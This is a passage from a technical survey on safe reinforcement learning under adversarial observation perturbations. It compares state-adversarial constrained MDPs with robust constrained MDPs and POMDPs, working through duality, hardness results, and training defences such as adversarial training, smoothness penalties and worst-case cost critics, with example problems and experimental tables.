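Papers on robust CMDPs also use different objectives. Bossens uses one law for both quantities, either the worst for the reward or the worst for the Lagrangian, whereas the formula above uses the worst law for each quantity separately.

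The shape of $\mathcal P$ affects how hard it is to find the worst law. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) recounts that, for arbitrary sets, even approximating the worst-case cost of a single policy is NP-hard. Most work therefore assumes rectangularity, meaning that nature can choose the worst case separately in each state. An $s$-rectangular set has the form $\mathcal P=\times_s\mathcal P_s$, and nature picks the laws for all actions in a state together. In an $(s,a)$-rectangular set, nature also picks the law for each action separately.

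Rectangularity can exaggerate the danger. Suppose a robot moves on a floor that is equally slippery everywhere, but how slippery is unknown. A rectangular set would also include floors that are slippery only where a slip would do the most harm. The SA-CMDP makes the same simplification, because $\nu$ can choose a different error in every state, even if the real error is a fixed GPS offset.

### What an attack does to a fixed policy

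For a fixed memoryless policy, the two models correspond exactly. When the adversary shows $\hat s$ in state $s$, the next state has the distribution $\sum_a\pi(a|\hat s)\,p(s'|s,a)$ from the adversary's MDP. Each permitted observation gives one candidate row of transition probabilities for state $s$, with an expected reward and cost. The adversary's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choice in another, so the uncertainty set is $s$-rectangular, which is why dynamic programming finds the worst adversary for a fixed policy.

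A standard robust CMDP keeps the reward and cost functions fixed, whereas in an SA-CMDP they change with the transition row. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues use a more general definition, whose uncertainty set contains pairs of a cost function and a transition law. Under that definition, the worst-case cost of a memoryless policy in an SA-CMDP equals the worst-case cost of that policy's fixed Markov chain under uncertainty.

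The link also gives an upper bound on the cost under attack that is easy to compute. An attack shifts each transition row by at most $\delta$ in total variation, where $\delta$ is the largest change a false observation can make to the policy's action distribution. A designer with software for robust MDPs could allow every row within $\delta$ of the unattacked one and increase the cost of each step by up to $\delta C_m$, where $C_m$ is the highest cost of a step. The result is never below the true worst-case cost, but it may be too high because it includes changes that no false observation could cause.

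### A robust policy that an observation attack defeats

Suppose the designer of the road agent trusts the sensor but is unsure how likely the road is to be blocked. At every step, including the first, this probability may be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent sees the true state and drives fast with probability $x$ on clear roads and $y$ on blocked ones.

The worst-case cost is $0.6y$ per step, so the budget of 0.1 requires $y\le1/6$. The budget does not limit $x$, because driving fast on a clear road never incurs a cost. A robust CMDP solver therefore returns $x=1$ and $y=1/6$, with a guaranteed reward of $0.4+0.6\times\tfrac16=0.5$.

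An adversary that shows "clear" on every blocked road makes this agent always drive fast. If half the roads are blocked, its cost is 0.5 per step, five times the budget. Enlarging the uncertainty set doesn't help. Even when the set allows up to 99% of the roads to be blocked, the solver lowers $y$ to about 0.101 but leaves $x$ at 1, and the agent's cost under attack on the original road is still 0.5 per step.

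Adding uncertain costs, so that an agent that chooses to drive slowly might end up driving fast, would not repair the model, because a robust CMDP's uncertainty set is fixed before the agent chooses a policy, whereas an SA-CMDP's depends on the policy. On a blocked road, an attacked agent's probability of driving fast can be anything between the smaller and the larger of $x$ and $y$. This range is $[0.2, 1]$ when $x=1$ and $y=0.2$, but contains only $0.2$ when $x=y=0.2$.

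A fixed uncertainty set that covers the attacks on every policy must allow the car to drive fast on blocked roads whatever the agent chooses. Every policy then has a worst-case cost of 0.5 per step, so the solver finds no feasible policy, even though $x=y=0.2$ meets the budget against every observation attack. A set small enough to make this policy feasible would exclude attacks on other policies.

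### Choosing the policy state by state

With a rectangular set and no budget, an optimal policy solves a separate small problem in each state. If $W$ is the best worst-case reward, then

$$W(s)=\max_{\pi(\cdot|s)}\;\min_{p_s\in\mathcal P_s}\;\sum_a\pi(a|s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p_s(s'|a)\,W(s')\Big].$$

The agent can combine the solutions because $\pi(\cdot|s)$ affects only state $s$. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that, for uncertainty sets suited to dynamic programming, one memoryless policy is best for every starting distribution. This policy can be deterministic if the sets are $(s,a)$-rectangular, but it may have to randomise if they are $s$-rectangular. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) cites an $s$-rectangular example in which every optimal robust policy randomises.

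Under observation attacks, the probabilities $\pi(\cdot|\hat s)$ apply in every state that the adversary can disguise as $\hat s$. In the three-state circle, the equation for state 1 holds only if the agent leaves under every label, while those for states 2 and 3 hold only if it stays under every label. All three equations constrain the same probabilities, so no policy satisfies them together.

The proofs break at the same place. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the subject, proves that the agent does equally well whether it or nature commits first:

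$$\max_\pi\min_{p\in\mathcal P}V_r^{\pi,p}=\min_{p\in\mathcal P}\max_\pi V_r^{\pi,p}.$$

Because the value is not concave in the policy, one of the paper's proofs applies a minimax theorem to a single step from a single state, then combines the results. In an SA-MDP, the single-step expression is linear in the policy and in the adversary's probabilities, so the theorem still applies to each state. But combining the results fails, because the best policy for one state may conflict with the best policy for another.

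This difference affects how hard it is even to decide whether any policy can meet the budget. In a rectangular robust CMDP with one budget, the smallest worst-case cost is the optimal value of an unconstrained robust MDP, which algorithms can approximate to any accuracy in polynomial time. In an SA-CMDP, deciding whether any memoryless policy can meet the budget is NP-hard. The earlier construction with logical clauses shows this when the budget is 0 and the agent incurs a cost of 1 whenever its answers leave a clause false. A feasible policy then exists exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause.

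The robust CMDP is also hard when it has several budgets. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues prove that deciding feasibility is then NP-hard, even with $(s,a)$-rectangular uncertainty sets, because a policy that keeps one cost low may raise another.

### Whether strong duality holds

The equation for committing first is also called strong duality, but it swaps the order of the agent and nature. Lagrangian methods require a different strong duality, which swaps the order of the policy and the multiplier $\lambda$. This second kind can fail for a rectangular uncertainty set even when the first kind holds.

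*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample with two states. The agent starts in the first state, where it earns 1 per step, but it must spend at least $\rho$ units of discounted time in the second, which is equivalent to an upper limit on its discounted time in the first. One action always keeps it in the first state. The other keeps it there with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and otherwise moves it to the second state, from which it returns after one step. The discount factor is 0.5.

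If the probability were known, reward and time in the second state would always add up to 2, and the best reward would be a linear function of $\rho$. When it is unknown, the reward is lowest if the agent moves easily, and the time in the second state is lowest if it moves with difficulty. A policy that guarantees $U$ units of time in the second state then guarantees a reward of

$$\frac{2-U}{1+U}.$$

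This curve lies below the straight line between its ends, and the dual bound lies on that line. For $\rho=1/9$, the best memoryless policy guarantees 1.700, while the dual bound is 1.727. These figures are recalculated because the paper's own illustration uses $\rho=1$, which no policy can meet. The highest threshold any policy can guarantee is $2/9$.

Choosing a policy at random at the start of each episode closes this gap, as it does in the SA-CMDP. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between never trying to move and always trying guarantees exactly 1.727 and meets the requirement. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* that strong duality holds in general for such mixtures of deterministic policies under Slater's condition.

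Their definition of a mixture's value averages the worst cases of the individual policies, as if nature knew which one the agent had drawn. This is stricter than having a single adversary face the whole mixture. In the road example, it raises the cost of the equal mixture of "fast only on clear" and "fast only on blocked" from 0.25 to 0.5 per step, the same cost the mixture has once an adversary has worked out which policy was drawn. The definition therefore suits an SA-CMDP whose adversary can watch the agent, and the proof carries over because averages are linear in the mixing probabilities. However, restricting the mixture to deterministic policies would hurt performance, as the three-state circle showed.

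When reward and cost have separate worst cases, duality leaves the problem of finding the best policy for a given $\lambda$, as in the SA-CMDP. Zhang, Shi and colleagues prove that greedy methods, which improve the action in each state using one table of values, cannot solve this problem in general. These methods do solve it for $R$-contamination sets, in which nature chooses the next state with probability $R$ and the state otherwise follows the estimated law. An observation attack doesn't have this form, because it can only move the agent to states that one of its own actions could reach.

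Earlier Lagrangian methods had no such guarantee. Wang, Miao and Zou introduced a robust primal-dual algorithm in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Ma and colleagues describe this work as assuming strong duality, while *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites it for the warning that strong duality may fail.

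### Methods that do without duality

A Lagrangian method can get stuck even when strong duality holds. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) constructs a problem with two possible transition laws in which the gradients of the objective and the constraint cancel at a poor policy. Every small change to that policy makes the Lagrangian worse, although a distant policy improves it by at least $3\gamma/(16(1-\gamma))$.

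They avoid adding the two gradients by using the epigraph form. Let $R(\pi)$ and $C(\pi)$ be the worst-case reward and cost. For a reward target $z$, the method looks for a policy with

$$\max\{\,z-R(\pi),\;C(\pi)-\kappa\,\}\le0$$

and finds the highest attainable target by bisection. Each update follows the gradient of whichever term is larger. The reformulation is exact without any duality, so it carries over to the SA-CMDP. At the two gates with a budget of 0.5, where the dual bound for memoryless policies is 0.5, it gives their true optimum of 0.25.

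Finding a policy is the weak point. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues claimed that gradient updates would find a near-optimal policy, but an erratum withdraws this result. The proof assumed that averaging the gradients of tied worst-case laws does not change the answer. The erratum's counterexample is $\max_{x\in[-1,1]}xy$, which equals 1 at $y=-1$ and $y=1$, but 0 at their average, $y=0$. Other papers, including those by Ma and colleagues and by Ganguly and colleagues, still compare their convergence rates with the withdrawn one.

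Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues show how such updates fail. In their example with three states and two possible laws, the method stays near a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505, although another policy achieves 0.1. They prove that the method succeeds without constraints if each policy has only one worst law, or if the set is $(s,a)$-rectangular. The question is open for $s$-rectangular sets.

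In an SA-CMDP, gradient updates can miss the best policy even when there is a single worst adversary. In the two-gate example without a budget, suppose that turning back at the first gate earns 0.6 and the only permitted adversary makes both gates look the same. The robot then passes each gate with the same probability $p$ and earns $0.6(1-p)+p^2$ on average. Starting from any $p$ below 0.3, gradient updates lower $p$ to 0 and stop at a reward of 0.6, though always passing earns 1. The theorem for robust MDPs relies on the agent being able to choose a separate action distribution in every state, which this robot cannot do.

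Ganguly and colleagues dispense with the bisection. They treat the objective as a cost to be minimised, $J_0$, and solve

$$\min_\pi\max\Big\{\frac{J_0(\pi)}{\lambda},\;C(\pi)-\kappa\Big\}$$

for one large $\lambda$. While the policy exceeds the budget, the second term usually dominates and the updates reduce the violation. Otherwise they improve the objective. In a simulated river where a swimmer must balance reward against danger, this took 49 seconds, compared with 191 for the epigraph method at $\gamma=0.9$, and only the new method found a feasible policy.

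The best policy under the combined objective slightly exceeds the budget. In the road example, let $J_0$ be 1 minus the worst-case reward per step and take $\lambda=50$, as in the paper's experiments. The best policy then drives fast with probability 0.23 on both labels and has a cost of 0.115 per step, 15% over budget. To prevent this, Ganguly and colleagues tighten the budget by a margin $\xi$ and prove that their algorithm then finds a feasible policy within $\epsilon$ of the optimum in a number of iterations proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$.

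The theorem requires the optimal policy to leave at least $\xi$ of the budget unused. Constrained optima usually use all of it, as in the road example, so this assumption excludes many of the problems for which a budget matters. Without it, the number of iterations grows to the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ and the policy may exceed the budget by $\epsilon$. Both results also require one policy to be best from every state, which fails in the three-state circle. They further require the estimated law to allow every transition that the true law allows. An observation attack can violate this second condition too, by inducing an action the agent would never take when its observations are true.

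If a worst-case cost exceeds its budget by more than a tolerance, Ma and colleagues' algorithm, RRPO, uses the next update to reduce that cost. Otherwise it tries to increase the reward and records the best acceptable policy so far. On a small grid, RRPO learned a longer path that stayed safe when the floor became slippery, whereas the non-robust version took the shortest path.

After $T$ iterations, the loss of reward and the violation are both at most of order $1/\sqrt T+d$, where $d$ is the largest total variation distance between two laws in the set. More training cannot remove the $d$ term. An early version of the paper omitted it, and a later version added it after public review found an error. In an SA-CMDP, the corresponding distance depends on the policy and can reach its maximum of 1 when a deterministic policy reacts to a false observation, which would make the guarantee vacuous.

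*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (2024) bounds both the change in worst-case reward and the constraint violation at each policy update. These bounds, too, are for a set of transition laws that stays the same when the policy changes. The paper's method applies to continuous states.

### An adversary that helps to determine the next state

*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) models the adversary as another actor, such as a driver who blocks a merging car. The next state is $s'=f(s,a,\bar a)+\omega$, where $\bar a$ is the adversary's action and $\omega$ is random noise. The agent sees the true state but has to learn $f$.

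The method replaces the Lagrangian with a rectified penalty, which charges the agent only for cost above the budget. In the notation of the SA-CMDP, the objective would be

$$\max_\pi\min_\nu\Big[V_r^{\pi\circ\nu}-\lambda\max\{0,\;V_c^{\pi\circ\nu}-\kappa\}\Big].$$

One adversary can now target both the budget and the reward. If some attack breaks the budget and $\lambda$ is large, the adversary gains most by breaking it. If no attack breaks the budget, the penalty is always zero, so the adversary minimises the reward. A linear penalty can't separate the two cases in this way.

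The penalty works well on the earlier examples. On the road, every $\lambda$ above 2 makes $x=y=0.2$ the unique optimum, while the ordinary Lagrangian either leaves many policies tied or selects the wrong one. At the two gates with a budget of 0.5, every $\lambda$ above 1.5 gives the correct memoryless policy, $p=0.5$, despite the duality gap. For a fixed memoryless policy, the worst adversary is also easy to find. The minimum above is the smaller of

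$$\min_\nu V_r^{\pi\circ\nu}\quad\text{and}\quad\min_\nu\big[V_r^{\pi\circ\nu}-\lambda(V_c^{\pi\circ\nu}-\kappa)\big],$$

and each is an ordinary MDP for the adversary. Searching for the best policy remains hard, since the agent still has to use one action distribution for several states.

For its own model, the paper proves that both total regret and total violation grow more slowly than the number of episodes $T$, so their averages per episode approach zero. The regret bound has the order

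$$\beta_T^{H}\,C^{H}\,H^{1.5}\sqrt{T\,\Gamma_T},$$

apart from a factor that depends on $\lambda$ and on the smoothness of the reward and cost. $H$ is the length of an episode, $\beta_T$ is the width of the confidence intervals for the dynamics, $\Gamma_T$ measures how hard the dynamics are to learn, and $C$ grows with the smoothness constants of the dynamics and the policies. With $C=2$ and 20 steps per episode, $C^H$ alone is about a million, so the bound may say little until the agent has had a very large number of episodes.

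The violation bound is also weaker than robust feasibility because it counts only the violation under the adversary that the algorithm plays in each episode, and another adversary might cause more. Regret, by contrast, uses the worst adversary for each policy.

An observation attack fits this model only if the agent's action is a complete table from observations to actions and the adversary's action is to choose the observation. But an agent that sees the true state could choose a different table in each state. If each table gave the same action for every observation, the attack would have no effect. In the road example, this agent would drive fast whenever the road is clear and one time in five when it is blocked, earning 0.6 under any attack. The best memoryless policy in the SA-CMDP earns 0.2.

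### The three models compared

The table covers finite models with one budget. Its hardness results for the SA-CMDP concern memoryless policies.

| | SA-CMDP | Robust CMDP | Constrained POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is uncertain | Which observation in $B(s)$ the adversary shows | The transition law, within a fixed set | The current state |
| What the agent sees | A possibly false observation | The true state | An observation drawn from a known distribution |
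| Policy form | Memoryless and often randomised; mixtures or memory can do better | Memoryless, possibly randomised; mixtures can do better | Based on the history or belief, possibly randomised |
| Worst-case cost of a fixed memoryless policy | Exact by dynamic programming | Exact by dynamic programming if the set is rectangular | No adversary; the ordinary cost is exact |
| Finding out whether any policy meets the budget | NP-hard | Polynomial time, to any chosen accuracy, if the set is rectangular | At least as hard as solving a POMDP |
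| Strong duality between policy and multiplier, under Slater's condition | Holds for mixtures; can fail for memoryless policies | Holds for mixtures; can fail for memoryless policies | Holds for randomised policies that use the history |
| One policy best from every starting state, without a budget | Need not exist among memoryless policies | Exists if the set is rectangular | Exists as a function of the belief |

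## What algorithms solve, and what they guarantee

Finding the best robustly feasible policy is NP-hard, so practical algorithms solve an easier problem. Some train the policy on attacked episodes, some penalise it for reacting to small changes in its observations, and others learn an estimate of the worst-case cost. None of the methods below is proven to return a policy that stays within its budget under every permitted attack.

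### Training on attacked episodes

The adversarial training of Liu and colleagues repeats three steps. The agent acts on false observations, so its actions come from $\pi(\cdot|\nu(s_t))$. A safe learning algorithm then improves the policy using the rewards and costs of those runs. Finally, the method recomputes the adversary for the new policy. The learning algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian, aims at

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\,\max_{\pi}\;V_r^{\pi\circ\nu}(\mu_0)-\lambda\big(V_c^{\pi\circ\nu}(\mu_0)-\kappa\big).$$

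Methods of this kind are called primal-dual, because they update the policy and the multiplier in turn. In its simplest form, with $\theta$ for the parameters of the policy network and $\eta_1,\eta_2$ for the step sizes, the update is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta_1\nabla_\theta\big[V_r^{\pi\circ\nu}-\lambda V_c^{\pi\circ\nu}\big],\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\lambda+\eta_2(V_c^{\pi\circ\nu}-\kappa)\}.$$

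This simple rule for $\lambda$ tends to overshoot. Suppose the road agent drives fast with the same probability $p$ on both labels, so its reward is $p$ and its cost is $p/2$ per step. The probability $p$ falls only while $\lambda$ is above 2, and $\lambda$ keeps rising until $p$ is down to 0.2. At that point $\lambda$ is still above 2, so $p$ keeps falling, and both continue to oscillate around their correct values. Liu and colleagues therefore use a PID controller, which also responds to the current size of the violation and how fast it is changing. They also widen the perturbation radius gradually during training, because a strong adversary at the start may keep the agent from exploring.

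Reward and cost come from the same attacked runs, so the method solves the version of the problem in which both share one adversary. For a fixed policy and a fixed adversary, the Bellman operator is a contraction, so the agent can reliably estimate its reward and cost under attack. For the joint updates of $\pi$ and $\lambda$, Liu and colleagues cite earlier proofs of convergence to a local optimum, but those proofs cover ordinary constrained problems, whereas here the adversary changes whenever the policy does. A policy that meets the budget under the exact maximum-cost adversary also meets it under every other adversary. This doesn't show that training will find such a policy, and the implemented attack is weaker than the exact adversary.

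### Why a frozen adversary is not enough

Suppose training on the road starts from the unattacked optimum, $x=1$ and $y=0.2$, and the adversary always shows "clear", which is a maximum-cost attack on this policy. If the designer freezes this adversary and trains against it, the agent lowers $x$ to 0.2. The agent never sees the label "blocked", so training doesn't constrain $y$. With a separate table entry for each label, $y$ would stay at 0.2 and the agent would reach the robust optimum by luck. In a neural network, the two labels share parameters, so $y$ may change too. If it rises to 0.9, the next adversary shows "blocked" at every step and causes a cost of 0.45, more than four times the budget.

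Training can also cycle without any drift. Swapping the labels is another maximum-cost attack on the unattacked optimum. The best response to it is $x=0.2$, $y=1$, because the agent now sees "blocked" only on clear roads, where driving fast incurs no cost. The worst adversary for this new policy shows the true labels, and the best response to those is $x=1$, $y=0.2$, where training began. In every round, the agent finishes with a reward of 0.6 and a cost of exactly 0.1 against the adversary it trained on, but its worst-case cost is 0.5.

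Training against each adversary half the time doesn't solve the problem if the budget applies only to the average cost. The average cost is $(x+y)/4$, so the policy $x=0.4$, $y=0$ would meet the budget, although its worst-case cost is 0.2. The designer needs a separate cost limit for each adversary. The constraint is then $y\le0.2$ under true labels and $x\le0.2$ under swapped labels, and together these give the robust optimum.

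An exact procedure for finite problems would be to find the best policy for the current list of adversaries, add that policy's worst adversary to the list, and repeat until the policy stays within budget under its worst adversary. The procedure must stop because there are finitely many deterministic adversaries. If the objective is the unattacked reward, the final policy is optimal because it is the best policy under some of the constraints and also satisfies the rest. But the list may grow very long, and finding the best policy in each round is a hard problem.

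Liu and colleagues update their adversary in every training epoch instead of waiting for the policy to converge. With small steps, this can prevent the cycle on the road. While $x$ is larger than $y$ and $\lambda$ is above 1, training against the swapping adversary lowers $x$ and raises $y$. Once $y$ is larger, the worst adversary changes and both effects reverse. The two probabilities therefore stay close, and the multiplier can bring both to about 0.2. There is no proof that this works in general.

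### What adversarial training achieved in 2022

Liu and colleagues trained policies against each of their two attacks, using the same six tasks and cost limit of 5 per episode as in their tests of undefended policies. The table shows average rewards without an attack and average costs under the maximum-cost (MC) and maximum-reward (MR) attacks.

| Task | Undefended: reward | MC-trained: reward | Cost under MC | Cost under MR | MR-trained: reward | Cost under MC | Cost under MR |
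|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 506 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 498 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 263 | 3.0 | 13.5 | 226 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 615 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 596 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 270 | 1.4 | 9.0 | 275 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 310 | 0.9 | 11.2 | 358 | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 122 | 1.9 | 9.0 | 123 | 5.7 | 3.0 |

In Car-Run, the cost under attack fell from 184 to about 0, while reward fell by 10%. Training with random noise instead left the cost at 184 under both attacks, so the choice of attack during training matters.

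However, the policies trained against the maximum-cost attack exceeded the limit under the maximum-reward attack in five of the six tasks. This again suggests that the implemented maximum-cost attack was weaker than the exact one. The policies trained against the maximum-reward attack did better overall but still exceeded the limit in three tasks under one of the two attacks. In Drone-Circle, the older maximum action difference attack also raised the cost of these policies to 12.3.

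Training against the maximum-cost attack reduced reward by 40% in Car-Circle and 56% in Drone-Circle, and this loss is harder to interpret. Some of it may be unavoidable, as in the road example, where the best robust policy earns a third of the unattacked optimum. But nobody knows the best robust reward in these simulated tasks, and training may have failed to reach it. One comparison in the same paper suggests that this happened in Car-Circle. Policies trained with FOCOPS against the maximum-reward attack earned 306, compared with 275 for PPO-Lagrangian, and had lower costs under both attacks. The Car-Run policies also left almost the whole cost allowance unused, even under attack.

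Training on four processor cores took from 4 hours for Car-Run to 7 days for Ant-Circle. Liu and colleagues warn that attacking the agent during data collection could be expensive in real applications and that training might be unstable on complex problems.

### Penalties for reacting to false observations

A designer can instead train the agent on true observations and penalise it for behaving differently on altered ones. Liu and colleagues adapted such a method from Zhang and colleagues' work on the SA-MDP. For each state $s$ that the agent visits, an attack finds an altered observation $\tilde s$, and training adds

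$$\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|\tilde s)\big)$$

to the loss it minimises. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is another measure of how far two distributions differ, and the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. The penalty treats the behaviour at $s$ as correct and changes only the response to $\tilde s$.

This method solves none of the three readings of the robust problem. Both the reward and the cost in its objective are unattacked values, and the penalty is the only term that concerns attacks. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, explain what such a penalty optimises for reward. If $\nu^*$ is the adversary that minimises reward, they prove that

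$$V_r^{\pi}-V_r^{\pi\circ\nu^*}\le\frac{2\max|R|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb E_{s\sim\rho^\pi}\Big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\nu^*(s))\big)\Big],$$

where the average is over the states that the unattacked agent visits. Reducing the penalty therefore reduces an upper bound on the reward that an attack can take away. They also report that the constant in Zhang and colleagues' original bound was wrong, and their correction matches the one derived above from the robot that leaves its post.

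The same paper derives similar bounds for two other methods. Radial penalises the policy for poor actions that an attack could make more likely, and WocaR-RL favours actions that remain good under attack. Each upper bound is the method's own training term plus the smoothness penalty, which helps explain why adding that penalty improves both methods in practice.

The performance difference lemma gives a similar bound for cost, with the same large factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$.

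In the road example, a penalty helps only if its weight is large enough. Suppose the agent maximises its unattacked reward minus $w|x-y|$, which uses total variation distance instead of KL divergence, under the usual budget on unattacked cost. The agent keeps $x=1$, $y=0.2$ if $w$ is below 0.5, and switches to the robust optimum, $x=y=0.2$, if $w$ is above 0.5. In the example with fallen trees and roadworks, any positive weight works, because every way of dividing the budget between the two earns the same reward and the penalty selects the equal division.

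A penalty can also protect against harmless attacks. If the sensor can only give false alarms, no attack raises the cost of the policy $x=1$, $y=0.2$. The penalty still applies on clear roads, where the two labels lead to different behaviour. When $w$ is above 1, the agent lowers $x$ to 0.2, and its unattacked reward falls from 0.6 to 0.2 while its worst-case cost does not improve.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the penalty preserved most of the reward but gave little protection. Compared with no defence, it lowered the cost under the maximum-cost attack from 184 to 14 in Car-Run and from 79 to 52 in Drone-Run, but raised it in the other four tasks, for example from 66 to 71 in Ant-Run and from 39 to 126 in Car-Circle. Using the paper's two attacks to choose $\tilde s$ sometimes stopped the agent from learning the task. Liu and colleagues blame a conflict between the objectives. The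 maximum-reward attack finds observations at which the agent would act in a more rewarding way, and the penalty then forces the agent to act there as it does in less rewarding states.

### Choosing the weight of the penalty

Andam and colleagues point out that a fixed penalty weight acts as a fixed Lagrange multiplier. Designers usually choose this weight by trying many values. Their method instead limits how much reward an attack may take away and adjusts the weight during training, raising it when the estimated loss is too high. The constraint concerns worst-case reward, so it is not a cost budget.

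The resulting guarantee is weaker than the formula suggests. To keep training stable, the implementation leaves out the part of the bound that accounts for changes between successive policies, and estimates the largest reward from recent runs. Andam and colleagues prove how far leaving out that part can allow a policy to violate the limit. In Walker2d, a simulated walking task, the version based on the smoothness penalty had a permitted loss of 10%, but its average episode reward fell by 33%, from 5,763 to 3,866, under the strongest attack. This comparison is only approximate because the limit applies to discounted reward.

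That version still did far better than the ordinary smoothness penalty, whose reward fell from 6,129 to 401 in the same task. In Hopper, another of the three tasks, that version did slightly worse than the ordinary penalty. The evaluation used 2,328 trained attackers against each method in each task, because the strength of a learned attack depends heavily on its settings. Testing one method in one task took about 1,380 processor-hours.

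### Learning the worst-case cost directly

A third family trains a critic to estimate the cost of an attack that continues in the future. TCRL, the method of Xu and colleagues, constrains this estimate in place of the ordinary cost. If $\Omega(s)$ is the set of actions that permitted observations could induce in state $s$, the critic should learn towards the target

$$c_t+\gamma\max_{a'\in\Omega(s_{t+1})}Q_c(s_{t+1},a').$$

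This is the worst-case cost Bellman operator, written for deterministic policies. If the critic were exact, the constraint would cover every adversary within the perturbation sets. The paper's objective uses the ordinary reward, so TCRL is closest to the interpretation that combines unattacked reward with worst-case cost, although the paper describes the training runs as attacked.

The target printed in the full paper, however, has a minimum where the operator has a maximum. The extended abstract by Xu and colleagues contains the same conflict. In the full paper's appendix, the proof that the operator is a contraction also uses a minimum. The appendix also claims that enlarging $\Omega$ gives a lower bound on the worst-case cost, but maximising over a larger set would give an upper bound. It is unclear from the two papers which version the experiments used.

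The difference can make a policy that exceeds its cost budget appear to meet it. Suppose a road agent always drives fast on "clear" and slowly on "blocked", with $\gamma=0.9$ and a budget of 1. Its true worst-case discounted cost is 5. A critic trained with the minimum would estimate only 0.5, because it would count no cost from the adversary after the current step.

Even with the maximum, the theorem applies to evaluating a fixed deterministic policy, whereas the experiments used policies that sample actions from a Gaussian distribution. Xu and colleagues claim only that training the policy and its multipliers converges to a local optimum under suitable conditions.

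TCRL also limits both how strongly rewards at different steps correlate and how suddenly their distribution changes. These constraints are meant to stop an attacker from predicting the agent's rewards, but they offer no guarantee in an SA-CMDP because the adversary already knows the policy and the environment.

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) develops a related idea for reward. Alternately training an agent and a separate adversary roughly doubles the number of environment steps required. The paper proves that, for a fixed policy, the adversary's value function is the negative of the agent's worst-case value function, so the method needs no separate learning process for the adversary. It replaces the strict limit on the adversary with a penalty for departing from a chosen distribution over permitted observations. Adding a cost budget would require a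 second worst-case critic for the cost.

### Attacks that build up over time

Xu and colleagues tested TCRL against an attack whose perturbations are linked from one step to the next. Their example is a light beam that gradually brightens in a car's camera until the car steers into the oncoming lane. Their attacker looks for actions with low reward and high cost, giving more weight to reward. They ran each policy for 50 episodes in four simulated tasks and averaged the results over ten random seeds. The table compares average costs for undefended policies, policies trained with Liu and colleagues' maximum-cost attack, and TCRL.

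| Task | Undefended, time-linked attack | Liu's method, time-linked attack | TCRL, time-linked attack | Liu's method, maximum-cost attack | TCRL, maximum-cost attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 75.4 | 25.3 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 15.6 |
| Ball-Run | 241.5 | 29.3 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Car-Circle | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| Car-Run | 30.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

TCRL had the lowest cost in every task under the time-linked attack, but Liu's method had a lower cost than TCRL in every task under the maximum-cost attack. Each defence therefore did better against the kind of attack it was built for.

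TCRL also had higher costs under the maximum-cost attack than under the time-linked attack in all four tasks, so the time-linked attack was not its worst case. In Car-Circle, the time-linked attack barely harmed even the undefended policy, which had a cost of 25.6 under the maximum-cost attack. The time-linked attack also raised TCRL's reward above its unattacked level in all four tasks, though it was supposed to lower the reward. Xu and colleagues credit the defence for this, but a poorly optimised attack could produce the same result.

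Removing the worst-case cost constraint from TCRL raised its cost under the time-linked attack in all four tasks, for example from 3.8 to 17.5 in Ball-Circle. The constraint's critic therefore helped reduce cost under this attack. This doesn't show that the critic estimated the worst case correctly, since even the version that takes a minimum would penalise some dangerous actions.

Low costs in such tests therefore do not establish robust feasibility. Running more episodes makes the estimated cost of each tested attack more precise but provides no information about untested attacks. Only exact dynamic programming or a bound that holds for the whole perturbation set can show that none of those attacks violates the constraint.

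### Fuel consumption in a hybrid car

*Constrained Optimal Fuel Consumption of HEV* (Yan and Sun, 2024) applies Liu and colleagues' objective and training procedure to a model of Toyota's hybrid system on a standard European driving cycle. The controller is trained to minimize fuel use while keeping the battery's charge within a permitted range. This range narrows towards the end of the trip so that the battery finishes near its balance point. The cost at each step is how far the charge is outside the range.

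A car can only estimate its battery charge from quantities such as voltage, current and internal resistance, and its actual speed differs from the planned speed. Yan and Sun therefore perturb both the charge and the speed that the controller observes. They consider random errors realistic for present cars. Deliberate attacks would become more plausible if the car had to send its readings over a network to a controller on a remote server.

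One study compares seven training approaches under five kinds of perturbation, including the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks, and reports that six of the seven approaches solve the problem. This suggests that the training methods can work outside the robot tasks Liu and colleagues developed them for. The evidence has the same limits as other tests with particular attacks, and it comes from one vehicle model on one driving cycle.
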